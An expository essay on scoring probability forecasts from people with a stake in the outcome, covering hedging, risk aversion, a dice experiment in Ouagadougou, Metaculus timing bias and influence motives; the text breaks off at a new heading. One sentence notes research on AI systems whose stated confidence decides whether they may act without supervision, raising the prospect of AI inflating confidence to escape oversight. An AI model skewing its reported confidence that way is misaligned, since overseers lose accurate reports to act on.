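# Evaluating forecasts made by people who care about the outcome

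## What forecast scores assume about the forecaster

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome is not yet known, such as a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because 0.7 is compatible with both rain and no rain. Forecasters and their clients therefore use scoring rules, which are formulas that calculate a score from the reported probability and the outcome. Glenn Brier proposed the best known in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed such rules during the 1970s into a principled way of assessing forecasts, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

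*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes two uses of scoring rules. They encourage a forecaster to think carefully and report honestly, and they let someone else measure, reward and rank forecasts afterwards. Both uses depend on the forecaster caring only about the score. That may be nearly true of a weather forecaster on a fixed salary, but it is not true of an analyst whose bank sells the shares she rates, an official defending a budget, or an employee predicting the fate of her own project. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) calls the assumption "patently false" for many real uses of forecasts.

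Here, a neutral forecaster cares only about her expected score and cannot affect the event, either by acting or by forecasting. An interested forecaster fails to meet at least one of those conditions. The evaluator is whoever scores, compares, pays for or relies on the forecasts.

### Why honesty pays for a neutral forecaster

An engineer believes with probability 0.6 that her product will ship on time. Her manager asks for a forecast and offers to pay her by the quadratic reward:

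1 − (x − r)²

Here r is the probability she reports, and x is 1 if the product ships on time and 0 if it does not. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so that more is better. (Brier's original sums the squared errors over both outcomes, which doubles every difference between forecasts and changes nothing else.)

Write p for what she really believes. She expects to collect 1 − (1 − r)² with probability p and 1 − r² with probability 1 − p. Her expected score is therefore

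p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²

Only the last term contains r. It is zero when r equals p and negative otherwise, so a neutral forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a rule proper if no other report has a higher expected score than her actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea back to at least I. J. Good in 1952.

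The same line of algebra gives the price of a lie. Reporting r while believing p costs (p − r)² in expected score, whatever p happens to be. This is the cost of misreporting, and for the engineer it looks like this:

| Report | Reward if it ships | Reward if it is late | Expected reward | Cost of misreporting | Same cost under the logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
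| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.311 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | unlimited |

The last column uses the other classic rule, the logarithmic score, which Good proposed in 1952. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln r if the product ships and ln(1 − r) if it does not. This rule is also strictly proper. The expected loss from misreporting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The two columns of losses are in different units, so only their shapes can be compared. The logarithmic loss grows without limit as the report approaches 0 or 1, while the quadratic loss for this engineer never exceeds 0.36, which is the loss from reporting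 0.

Slightly misreporting a probability lowers a forecaster's expected reward very little. If a manager scales the quadratic reward to a maximum of $100, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.7 loses exactly one dollar in expectation. That is enough to keep a forecaster honest if they have no stake in the outcome, but it is a weak restraint on one who does.

The quadratic and logarithmic rewards belong to a large family, which Gneiting and Raftery describe completely. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of her belief p, so its graph curves upwards everywhere. For the quadratic reward, this expected score is 1 − p + p². Each report r corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at r. If a forecaster believes p but reports r, her expected score is the height of that line at p. Misreporting therefore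 lowers her expected score by the gap between the line and the curve at p.

Some rules that look sensible do not belong to the family. Suppose the manager pays r dollars if the product ships and 1 − r if it does not. An engineer who believes the probability is 0.6 earns $0.52 on average by reporting 0.6 and $0.60 by reporting 1.0, so the engineer should claim certainty. People do learn to exploit such rules. In a laboratory experiment by Bessler (1989), subjects who made probability forecasts under an improper rule behaved as the theory predicts when they forecast over many periods, though inexperienced subjects could miss the best strategy early on.

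A plain success rate, which counts how often the outcome rated more likely came true, is proper but not strictly proper. The engineer's expected score is the same whether she reports 0.51, 0.99 or the 0.6 she believes, so even a slight wish to seem confident is enough to determine what she reports.

### The conditions behind the proof

The expected score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability, with no other terms. This calculation describes the engineer only if four things are true of her.

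- A unit of score is worth the same to her in every outcome. A dollar must matter as much after a missed deadline as after a successful launch, and the last dollar of the reward as much as the first (economists call this linear utility).
- She gains nothing from the report itself. If a high forecast wins her a larger team or a reputation for confidence, she has an influence motive, and the formula lacks a term for it.
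- She has no power over the event. The proof holds p fixed while r varies, which fails if she can speed up or delay the work once she has forecast, or if the forecast itself makes colleagues work differently.
- Her wishes have not shaped her belief. The reward draws out whatever p she holds. If hope has lifted her belief from 0.5 to 0.6, she will report 0.6 in perfect honesty and a strictly proper rule will have done its job.

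A forecaster who breaks the condition on wishes is still sincere, unlike one who breaks any of the other three. Psychologists call it desirability bias when someone believes an outcome is more likely because she wants it. Paying her for honesty doesn't directly remove this bias, although rewarding accuracy may prompt her to think harder.

Work that relaxes one of these conditions tends to keep others. Boutilier studies experts who care about the decision their forecast informs, such as a manager who misstates demand for certain products to steer research money to her division, or a member of a hiring committee who misstates the odds that a candidate will accept a rival offer. He cites earlier work by Shi and colleagues on experts who can change the probabilities after reporting, and notes that those experts care only about the payment. A real engineer may well violate several conditions at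 once.

### From rigidity to the no-stakes condition

The condition that a unit of score be worth the same everywhere has the longest history. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who held that probabilities are only degrees of belief, measured them in *Theory of Probability* (1974) with payoffs from bets, scoring rules and promissory notes that pay if an event occurs. He knew that money does not have constant value. A risk-averse person gets less from each further dollar, so under the quadratic reward a risk-averse engineer has an incentive to move her forecast towards 0.5. Reporting 0.5 guarantees her 0.75 and lowers her average reward by only 0.01.

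De Finetti's answer was what he called the hypothesis of rigidity. If the sums are small, a curved utility function is almost straight over the range that matters, so the curve barely affects the measurement. Angelini and Maturo (2016), in *The Monetary Scale and the Scale of Utility*, say that utility has to replace money as the scale once an amount is large for the person. They also recommend measuring utility over a person's whole fortune rather than her latest gain, because her judgments may change when her fortune does.

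The hypothesis fails once the person's whole fortune is considered. In *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, Kadane and Winkler (1987) accounted for all the uncertainty in the expert's wealth, not just the payments for the forecast, and found that small payments do not suffice. Suppose the engineer will lose her job if the product is late, and an extra dollar would then be worth twice as much to her as it would if she kept the job. Her outcome weights are what a unit of score is worth to her under each outcome. Cutting the reward from a dollar to a cent makes the forecast matter less to her, but the ratio between the weights is still two to one, and that ratio determines which report she prefers. She still gains by hedging, which means choosing a report that pays more in the outcome where she is otherwise worse off.

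Kadane and Winkler therefore proposed an "extended hypothesis of rigidity". It keeps de Finetti's small payments and adds that the expert's fortune, apart from what she earns by forecasting, must be independent of the events she forecasts. In a companion paper, in manuscript by 1986 and now available as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (2012), they call the added requirement the no-stakes condition, meaning that the expert has no other stake in whether the event occurs.

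The companion paper compares three procedures: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. With linear utility, all three recover the forecaster's true belief. With curved utility, lotteries still do if the no-stakes condition holds. The usual explanation is that a lottery has only two prizes, so the curvature between them doesn't matter. Scoring rules and promissory notes recover the belief only if the no-stakes condition holds and the payments also shrink towards zero. When the forecaster has both curved utility and an outside stake, all three procedures can return a number other than the true belief. The most extreme distortions that Kadane and Winkler report come from an example with a market at equilibrium.

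The no-stakes condition is hard to meet because people who know enough about an event to be worth asking usually gained that knowledge through a job, an investment or a cause that gives them a stake in the outcome.

### Why a bonus for shipping can leave the forecast honest

It would be easy to conclude that anyone with a stake will misreport. The algebra does not support that. Suppose the engineer receives a bonus v if the product ships, on top of the quadratic reward. She expects to collect the bonus with probability p, so her expected payoff is

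1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)² + vp

The new term vp does not contain r, so she expects the same bonus whatever she reports, and the best report is still r = p. With v = 10, she expects 6.76 if she honestly reports 0.6 and 6.67 if she reports 0.9, a difference of 0.09, as before. The result holds for a bonus of any size, including a negative one, as with a competitor who profits when the product is late.

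Gneiting and Raftery briefly state the general version, that a strictly proper rule remains strictly proper when any amount that depends only on the outcome is added to it. The addition tilts the convex curve and every line touching it by the same amount, so the gaps between them do not change. Boutilier allows for the same addition by writing the logarithmic rule with an arbitrary constant for each outcome. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* finds, equivalently, that forecasters with linear utility report honestly under all three procedures, even when they have outside stakes.

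The result that a bonus is harmless requires that the engineer has linear utility, that the bonus does not depend on the report, and that the engineer cannot change the outcome's probability, p. If the manager pays the bonus only to engineers who "beat their forecast", the bonus v depends on the report r, and the result no longer follows. Caring about the outcome does harm only through some additional mechanism, and different mechanisms produce different errors.

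| Channel | Everyday case | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Curved utility or unequal outcome weights | An engineer needs the money more if the launch fails | Away from the outcome she hopes for; with curved utility and no stake, towards 0.5 |
| Influence motive | A division head forecasts demand for a product whose budget depends on the figure | Towards whatever number brings about the favoured decision |
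| Wishful belief | A supporter predicts that her own team will win | Too high for the desired outcome, though sincerely reported |
| Power to act | A contractor predicts a delay and controls the pace of work | Towards 0 or 1, with the event pushed to match |
| Forecast that changes the event | A bank's customers read a prediction that it will fail | Either way: the forecast can fulfil or defeat itself |

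A forecaster's stake in the outcome is not enough to determine which way her forecasts will be biased. An engineer who gets a bonus for shipping will report too low a probability of shipping if she hedges against losing the bonus. If the bonus makes her hopeful, she will believe and report too high a probability. These effects can cancel, so a record with no average bias does not show that she is neutral.

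The harmless-bonus result also has a practical limitation. Suppose the bonus is $50,000 and the forecast reward is at most $100. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 lowers her expected reward by one dollar. If the higher number persuades the manager to leave a tester on the project, and the tester raises the chance of shipping by one in ten thousand, the misreport increases her expected bonus by about five dollars. A large stake is harmless only if the forecast has no way of affecting the bonus, which would be surprising in most workplaces.

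### What an evaluator risks by ignoring this

A neutral forecaster scores badly because she knew too little or was unlucky. If she cares about the outcome, that interest may also have skewed her forecast, and the score doesn't show whether interest or ignorance was the cause.

Suppose that half of a firm's products have a 0.8 chance of shipping on time, the other half have a 0.4 chance, and the engineer can tell which are which. If she reported these probabilities honestly, she would average 0.80 under the quadratic reward. But she wants every product to keep its funding, so she adds 0.2 to each forecast, reporting 1.0 and 0.6, and her average falls to 0.76. A colleague who cannot tell the products apart and always reports the overall rate of 0.6 also averages 0.76. The two rank equally, even though only the engineer's forecasts show which products are more likely to be late. A manager who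 knew about the added 0.2 could subtract it and recover her honest forecasts.

A calibration check compares the forecasts with how often the events happened. Here it would show that products the engineer rated at 1.0 shipped 80% of the time and products she rated at 0.6 shipped 40% of the time. An honest optimist who believed those forecasts would have the same record. Feedback on that record might help the optimist, but it would not help the engineer, who already knows the right probabilities. Calibration can also make a forecaster look better than she is. Gneiting and Raftery define it as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so a forecaster with some control over the events can improve it by changing her forecasts or by influencing what happens.

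Averaging many forecasts is a common way to reduce individual error, and it works best when the errors are unrelated. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting* that combining forecasting methods is more valuable when the methods are diverse enough that their errors are not highly correlated. A shared interest in the outcome is a source of correlated error. If ten engineers on the same project each give a probability that is 0.2 too high, their average is also 0.2 too high, and their agreement may make it look more trustworthy than any single forecast.

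A manager who wants to use one score both to keep a forecaster honest and to evaluate her has a problem even if she has no stake in the outcome. Winkler showed that payoffs designed for these two purposes are compatible only if the payoff is logarithmic. He attributed the conflict to the different situations of the forecaster and the person using her predictions.

Comparing interested forecasters is also difficult because they usually predict their own projects, and scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of events, as Gneiting and Raftery stress. An honest engineer whose product has a 0.95 chance of shipping expects a score of about 0.95, while an equally honest one whose product has a 0.6 chance expects 0.76. Weather forecasters adjust for this with skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical average, by the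 improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. However, skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. This result is much more useful to a weather service with thousands of forecasts on file than to a manager whose engineers have each shipped a dozen products.

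## How a stake in the event shifts the reported probability

An engineer who gets a bonus for shipping has reason to forecast honestly only if an extra dollar is worth the same to her in both outcomes. If she would need the money more after a delay, she gains by hedging, which means reporting a lower chance of shipping than she believes. The size of that shift depends on the ratio between what an extra dollar is worth to her in each outcome.

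### The outcome-weight formula

Let w1 be what a unit of score is worth to her if the product ships, and w0 what it is worth if the product is late. Write S1(r) and S0(r) for the scores she collects in each case after reporting r. She wants the largest possible value of

w1·p·S1(r) + w0·(1 − p)·S0(r)

Dividing this by w1·p + w0·(1 − p) does not change which report is best, because r does not appear in the divisor. After the division, the two coefficients add up to 1:

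q·S1(r) + (1 − q)·S0(r), where q = w1·p / (w1·p + w0·(1 − p))

This is the expected score of a neutral forecaster who believes q, and under a strictly proper rule she maximises it only by reporting q. The engineer believes p, but she maximises the same quantity, so she also reports q. The argument does not depend on the quadratic reward, so switching to the logarithmic one would not help. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, trace the result to a lemma that the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1982.

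The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. She reports the odds she believes multiplied by w1/w0. If a dollar is worth half as much to her after a launch as after a delay, she halves the odds, so a belief of 0.1 becomes a report of 0.05, 0.5 becomes 0.33 and 0.9 becomes 0.82. She reports beliefs of 0 and 1 unchanged, and the largest shifts, about 0.17, are for beliefs near the middle of the scale.

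### Hedging

Suppose the engineer's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption under which an extra dollar is worth 1 divided by her wealth. She will have $200,000 if the product ships and $100,000 if it does not, and the payments for her forecast are small. Measuring wealth in thousands of dollars, w1 is 1/200 and w0 is 1/100, so w1 is half of w0. Her belief of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5, which she halves to 0.75, so she reports a probability of 0.43.

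The engineer has a lot riding on the launch, but she understates its probability because a low forecast insures her against a delay. Under the quadratic reward, reporting 0.43 instead of the 0.6 she believes raises her score from 0.64 to 0.82 if the product is late and lowers it from 0.84 to 0.67 if it ships. Her expected score falls by about 0.03, which she accepts because the higher score comes when the product is late and she is poorer. A manager who assumes that every project engineer is an optimist and lowers her 0.43 to 0.33 moves further from what she believes.

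The formula gives her best report but not how strongly she will prefer it. If the reward is at most $100, hedging is worth about as much to her as an extra five dollars paid only if there is a delay. Many people would not bother to work out the best hedge, and others would rather report honestly than collect the gain.

### What larger payments add

Raising the payment gives the engineer more reason to think about her forecast, but it also adds a second distortion. The score now changes how rich she is in each outcome, so the outcome weights depend on what she reports. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive the general result for a risk-averse forecaster whose only income is the score. She multiplies her probability for each outcome by what an extra dollar would be worth to her in that outcome, counting the score, and rescales the results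 to add up to 1. With two outcomes and no outside stake, this moves every report towards 0.5.

The engineer also has an outside stake, and the two effects combine. The table shows her best report under the quadratic reward, with logarithmic utility and the same wealth of 200 or 100.

| What she believes | Tiny payments | Reward of up to 100 | Reward of up to 1,000 | Reward far larger than her wealth |
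|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

No column recovers all three beliefs. Larger payments outweigh the stake, which helps when her belief is 0.6, but the pull towards 0.5 then becomes the main distortion. At 0.9 both distortions lower the report, so paying more makes the report less accurate. At 0.3 they oppose each other, and at some reward between 100 and 1,000 they would happen to cancel and she would report exactly 0.3.

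Larger payments can make a forecaster with no stake shade her report more or less, depending on how her relative risk aversion (her dislike of gambling a given share of her money) changes with income. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that the shading grows with the payments if relative risk aversion rises with income, and shrinks if it falls. If it is constant, multiplying all the payments by ten does not change her report.

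The distortion is harder to picture with more than two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a product a 0.65 chance of shipping on time, 0.30 of shipping late and 0.05 of cancellation. Under the logarithmic score and one standard risk-averse utility function, her best reports are 0.51, 0.35 and 0.14. The reported chance of cancellation is nearly three times her real estimate, and the reported chance of shipping late has risen past one third, so she is not just moving every number towards an equal split. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that a firm that treats such reports as the forecaster's real beliefs can approve a project when those beliefs are less favourable and reject it when they are more favourable. This cannot happen with only two outcomes, because a higher belief then always produces a higher report.

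### The Ouagadougou experiment

In *Eliciting Beliefs* (2010), Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich prove that under any proper rule, a bonus paid when the event happens lowers a risk-averse forecaster's report. They tested their predictions with real money in June 2009, in an experiment with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. They chose the city partly because the exchange rate allowed them to offer large sums. Subjects in the control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9) from the forecast alone. In the group with the highest incentives, the maximum was 40,000 francs, slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary.

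Each subject considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, the subject picked one of 149 numbered options, each listing one payment if the event happened and one if it did not. The payments followed the quadratic reward, so picking an option was equivalent to reporting a probability. The instructions never mentioned beliefs or probabilities. At the end, the experimenter drew one of the 30 events, rolled the dice and paid everyone in the session according to their choice for that event.

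The experimenters assigned people to sessions at random, with two sessions and at least 41 people for each of seven treatments. The table covers the ten simplest events, such as a number between 1 and 25 coming up out of 100. The crossing point is the probability at which the fitted curve of reports matches the true probability. Subjects tended to report probabilities that were too high below that point and too low above it. The last two columns are derived from the same fitted curves.

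| Treatment | Payment | Crossing point | Report at a true 60% | Report at a true 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Up to 4,000 francs for the forecast | 0.480 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Low stake | As control, plus 2,000 if the event happens | 0.425 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| High stake | As control, plus 8,000 if the event happens | 0.393 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Low hedging | As control, plus 2,000 to keep or bet at double | 0.493 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
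| High hedging | As control, plus 2,000 to keep or bet at four times | 0.402 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| High incentives | Up to 40,000 for the forecast | 0.501 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Hypothetical | Flat 3,000, whatever the forecast | 0.499 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The bonuses lowered reports, as the theory predicts, and the larger bonus lowered them more. When the true probability was 0.80, the control report was 0.74 and the high-stake report was 0.64. The effect was mostly on likelier events, with no clear difference for the rarest ones. Subjects also hedged less than expected utility theory implies. A risk-averse subject with the low stake should have switched from reporting above the truth to reporting below it at 0.25, where the bonus offsets the difference between the two forecast payments. One with the high stake should have reported below the truth at every probability.

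Dice isolate this mechanism well because a subject who can calculate the odds has little room for wishful thinking. But the numbers from dice experiments are hard to apply to a workplace, where the stake may be thousands of times larger than any payment for the forecast and the evaluator may not know the stake exists.

Multiplying the payments by ten sharply flattened the reports, so higher pay made this group's forecasts less truthful. Subjects on a flat fee came closest to the true probabilities on average but were noisier, ranking neighbouring events in the wrong order about 1.7 times in the simple series, against 1.1 times in the control group. Armantier and Treich conclude that an evaluator might reasonably prefer flat-fee forecasts if she can tolerate noise to avoid bias.

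Money does not explain all of the results. When events with the same probabilities were described in a more complicated way, for instance as the sum of the two dice, the reports moved further towards 0.5. Expected utility theory does not predict that shift, so caution about a difficult question can look like hedging.

### When the forecaster can also bet

The engineer's stake so far has been fixed by her job. She may instead be able to choose it, by buying shares in the company or betting on the launch. Suppose each dollar she bets brings a profit of k dollars if the product ships and is lost if it does not. If she is risk-averse she keeps betting until one more dollar would gain her nothing, which happens when

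k·p·w1 = (1 − p)·w0

This rearranges to p·w1 / ((1 − p)·w0) = 1/k. The left-hand side is the odds she reports under the outcome-weight formula. As long as she bets something but less than the maximum, her best report is therefore 1/(1 + k), which does not depend on her belief. At double-or-nothing odds, where k is 1, she reports 0.5 over a range of beliefs and adjusts the size of her bet instead. Her forecast matches the price at which she can trade, so a manager can learn more about what she thinks from her bet. Once she has bet all she can, the bet acts as an ordinary fixed stake.

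In Ouagadougou, subjects with access to a bet tended to bet heavily on likely events and report lower probabilities for them than the control group did, using the forecast to insure the bet. Their reports still varied with how likely the event was, and many subjects bet a little on unlikely events and held something back on likely ones. Armantier and Treich point out that a forecaster with no stake when she reports can still hedge afterwards, and that planning to do so can change her report. Asking her to declare her interests when she reports would miss this.

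### Why choices alone cannot separate belief from value

A manager who knew the engineer's wealth in each outcome and her attitude to risk could work out the outcome weights. But the same prize can also be worth more to her in one outcome than in another for reasons her wealth doesn't reveal, which economists call state-dependent utility. She might be too ashamed after a failed launch to enjoy anything she bought, or so happy after a successful one that money hardly mattered.

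In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued that fair betting odds need not be degrees of belief, because the value of a prize to a person may depend on the outcome in which she receives it. A person's fair odds are those at which she would take either side of a small bet, and de Finetti and others had treated them as a measure of what she believes. An expected-utility calculation multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value of the prize in that outcome. If the probability of one outcome is doubled and the value of every prize there is halved, the products stay the same, and so do the person's choices, even after the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

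The engineer's 0.43 has at least two explanations. She may believe 0.6 and value a dollar half as much if the product ships as if it is delayed, which gives weights of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for shipping and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for a delay. Or she may believe 0.43 and value a dollar equally in both cases, which gives weights of 0.43 and 0.57. Both pairs are in the ratio of three to four, so she would accept and refuse the same small bets either way, and her answers under any scoring rule paid in dollars would be the same too.

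Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrate the point with an example in which a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen next month, and a trader regards even odds as fair for small bets paid in dollars. A yen is worth twice as many dollars if the rate is 100, so the same trader will regard two-to-one odds in favour of 100 as fair for small bets paid in yen. Her dollar bets imply a probability of 1/2 for that rate and her yen bets imply 2/3, yet both sets of bets are consistent. Her choices do not show which currency keeps a constant value for her, so they cannot establish which probability is her belief.

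The three also explore a possible solution, which is to ask her to rank imaginary prospects in which a random device determines both the prize and the state of the world. That requires taking her word about choices she will never face. Armantier and Treich cite a related 1995 result by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra. It shows that a broad class of methods cannot recover beliefs without bias when the experimenter cannot observe the stakes, even if the experimenter knows the person's utility function and can run several experiments. An evaluator therefore needs evidence beyond the forecaster's choices, such as her contract, her investments, or how often the events she forecast happened.

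### Early payment and unequal weights

Outcome weights can differ even if the forecaster's wealth is the same under every outcome. If the public remembers forecasts of a financial crisis only when a crisis comes, being right then is worth more than being right in a quiet year. An economist who believes the chance of a crisis is 0.1, and who values a good score five times as much after a crisis, does best by reporting 0.36. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

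Hoga and Lehmann found the same structure in a common type of question, which asks whether something will happen before a deadline. The platform or employer usually scores the forecast as soon as the event happens, but if it doesn't happen, the forecaster has to wait until the deadline for her score. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards will therefore give more weight to the score she would receive if the event happened early.

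Suppose the product ships before the deadline with probability p, that e is the part of this probability that falls early, and that a reward received early is worth 1 + d times one received at the deadline. The early part has weight 1 + d and everything else has weight 1, so w1·p becomes p + e·d and w0 is 1. The outcome-weight formula then gives Hoga and Lehmann's result:

best report = (p + e·d) / (1 + e·d)

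With a true probability of 0.5, a probability of 0.2 that the event happens early and a discount rate of 0.5, the best report is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. If the manager had asked whether the product would miss the deadline, the engineer would have reported 0.455, because only a "no" could then arrive early. Some questions can be settled early in either direction, such as whether a named person will become the next chief executive. The direction of the bias then depends on which early answer is more likely.

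Forecasts of when something will happen are also distorted. If an event is equally likely at any moment in a window, the honest probability that it falls in the first half is 0.5. But a forecaster whose continuous discount rate is 1 over the window does best under a common score for such forecasts by reporting 0.62.

To test whether people respond to this, Hoga and Lehmann used data from Metaculus, an online platform where forecasters earn reputation points under a logarithmic score. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 had a scheduled answer, such as which party would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could come true early but could be ruled out only at the deadline, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. The main comparison used these two groups and 202 forecasters, each of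 whom had made at least 80 predictions on at least 40 questions of each type.

For each forecaster, the researchers fitted one line relating predictions to how often the events happened on scheduled questions, and another for unscheduled ones. They weighted the predictions so that the two groups of questions covered similar topics, then averaged the differences between the lines across forecasters. The slope was 1.07 for scheduled questions and 0.129 lower (standard error 0.012) for unscheduled ones. For events that happened 30% of the time, the fitted lines give an average prediction of 32.9% on scheduled questions and 36.4% on unscheduled ones. For events that happened 70% of the time, the unscheduled figure is 79%. At 90% it is an impossible 100.4%, a sign that a straight line fits badly near the top.

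The gap is well established, but its cause is less certain. Forecasters may simply expect change to come sooner than it does. Hoga and Lehmann reply that predictions were too low in a small set of questions asking whether something would *not* happen, and that a mental bias would be unlikely to produce this. Their result is good evidence against a general habit of giving high numbers, but weaker evidence against the idea that forecasters overestimate change, since someone who overestimates the chance of a dissolution will also underestimate the chance that it doesn't happen.

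The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. A forecaster would go from 32.9% to 36.4% only if a score were worth about 17% more when the event happens. Half of the forecasts in the data had horizons shorter than 118 days. If early success brought the points forward by that long, forecasters would need a discount rate of around 60% a year to produce this gap, and one above 300% to produce the gap at 70%. People may be more impatient for reputation points than for money, but impatience probably isn't the whole explanation. Hoga and Lehmann, by contrast, suspect that their figures understate how much fully self-interested forecasters would shift their reports, partly because people like to be honest and partly because many may not have noticed the incentive.

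They examine four remedies and find a drawback in each:

- Paying more for later answers would cancel the discounting, but the evaluator would have to know each forecaster's discount rate.
- Asking about a fixed date, and holding back every score until then, removes the incentive. They recommend this for most purposes. A manager would ask whether the product will have shipped by 1 January and pay nobody before that day, even if it shipped in October. She would need several such dates to learn about timing, and colleagues may still congratulate the engineer in October.
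- Removing rewards and scores altogether also removes the reason to take care, and reputation can distort forecasts without any payment, as it may have done on Metaculus.
- Correcting the forecasts afterwards requires knowing how far each forecaster has shifted her report, and the Metaculus averages are a poor guide to that, because the shift depends on the person's impatience and on how long she expects to wait.

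## How a wish to influence others shifts the forecast

Even an engineer with no reason to hedge may misreport if her manager will use the forecast to decide something she cares about, such as whether the project keeps its staff. She then stands to gain both from the forecast's accuracy and from the decision it leads to. Unlike a bonus for shipping, the gain from the decision depends on what she reports.

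### Two payments for one forecast

Write h(r) for the benefit that a report of r brings her, γ for how much she values that benefit, and β for how much she values a unit of score. Under the quadratic reward she chooses r to maximise

γ·h(r) − β·(p − r)²

Only the ratio γ/β affects her choice. The model is a version of Boutilier's, in which an expert has an interest in the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse it in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, thinking partly of AI systems whose stated confidence determines whether they may act without supervision.

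Suppose the manager assigns testers in proportion to the forecast, so that h(r) = r. Raising the report a little brings the engineer γ per unit, while the cost of misreporting grows at the rate 2β(r − p). She stops where the two are equal:

r = p + γ/(2β)

If γ/β is 0.2, she adds 0.1 to whatever she believes, so she reports 0.7 when she believes 0.6. Suppose the quadratic reward pays at most $100 and each extra 0.1 in the forecast is worth $2 to her. Reporting 0.7 gains her testers worth $2 to her and costs her $1 in expected reward. Reporting 0.8 would gain her $4 and cost her $4, leaving her no better off than if she had reported 0.6.

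Even a weak wish to influence others shifts the engineer's report, because a small step away from her true belief barely lowers her expected score. Going from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers it by one cent and brings in 20 cents' worth of testers. Paying more for accuracy shrinks the shift but doesn't remove it. With a maximum reward of $1,000, she would still add 0.01. This assumes linear utility. If she is risk-averse, a larger reward also brings back the pull towards 0.5.

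Under the logarithmic reward, the shift becomes (γ/β)·r(1 − r), so with the same ratio of 0.2, someone who believes 0.6 reports 0.65 and someone who believes 0.9 reports 0.92. The two scores have different units, so only the pattern is comparable. Inflating a forecast that is already close to 1 sharply lowers the expected score under this rule, whereas under the quadratic rule everyone who believes 0.9 or more reports 1.

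Decisions are often all-or-nothing. Suppose the manager continues the project if the forecast is at least 0.65 and cancels it otherwise, and continuation is worth 0.04 of a unit of score to the engineer, or $4 when the maximum reward is $100. If the engineer believes the probability is p, reporting 0.65 instead lowers the expected score by (0.65 − p)². This loss is at most 0.04 when p is between 0.45 and 0.65, so an engineer with a belief in that range reports exactly 0.65. An engineer with a belief below 0.45 reports honestly because lying would lose more than continuation is worth, and one with a belief above 0.65 has no need to lie.

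| What she believes | Report if the benefit rises with the forecast | Report if the project continues at 0.65 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If the manager knows that every forecast is 0.1 too high, she can subtract the 0.1, except where reports have reached 1. But when forecasts bunch at the bar, she cannot tell a project with a 0.46 chance from one with a 0.64 chance, and no correction will separate them. Forecasts far from the bar are still honest, so a good record on easy cases is little evidence of honesty when the decision is close.

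Four dollars is a very small stake in keeping a project going. An engineer who was certain that the product would be late would still report 0.65 if continuation were worth more than $42.25 to her, because the lie can cost her at most that much.

Lovén and Tarkoma show that if a manager makes her decision less abrupt to avoid bunching, she can't also decide well. Suppose she wants to approve every project whose chance of success is above some break-even point and reject all the others. She can't do this with a rule under which the chance of approval rises in a straight line with the report. Any rule that does sort the projects correctly, including one with a suitably raised bar, leads everyone whose chance of success is between the break-even point and the bar to give the same report, so the bunching comes from her wish to use the forecast decisively.

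A forecaster who wants to influence a decision may have reason to overstate or understate a probability. In Boutilier's running example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, when she will rent a banquet hall instead. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he exaggerates the chance of rain, though he doesn't care whether it actually rains. An engineer who would rather move to another project has a similar reason to understate the chance that the current one will ship.

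### Forecasts that nobody scores

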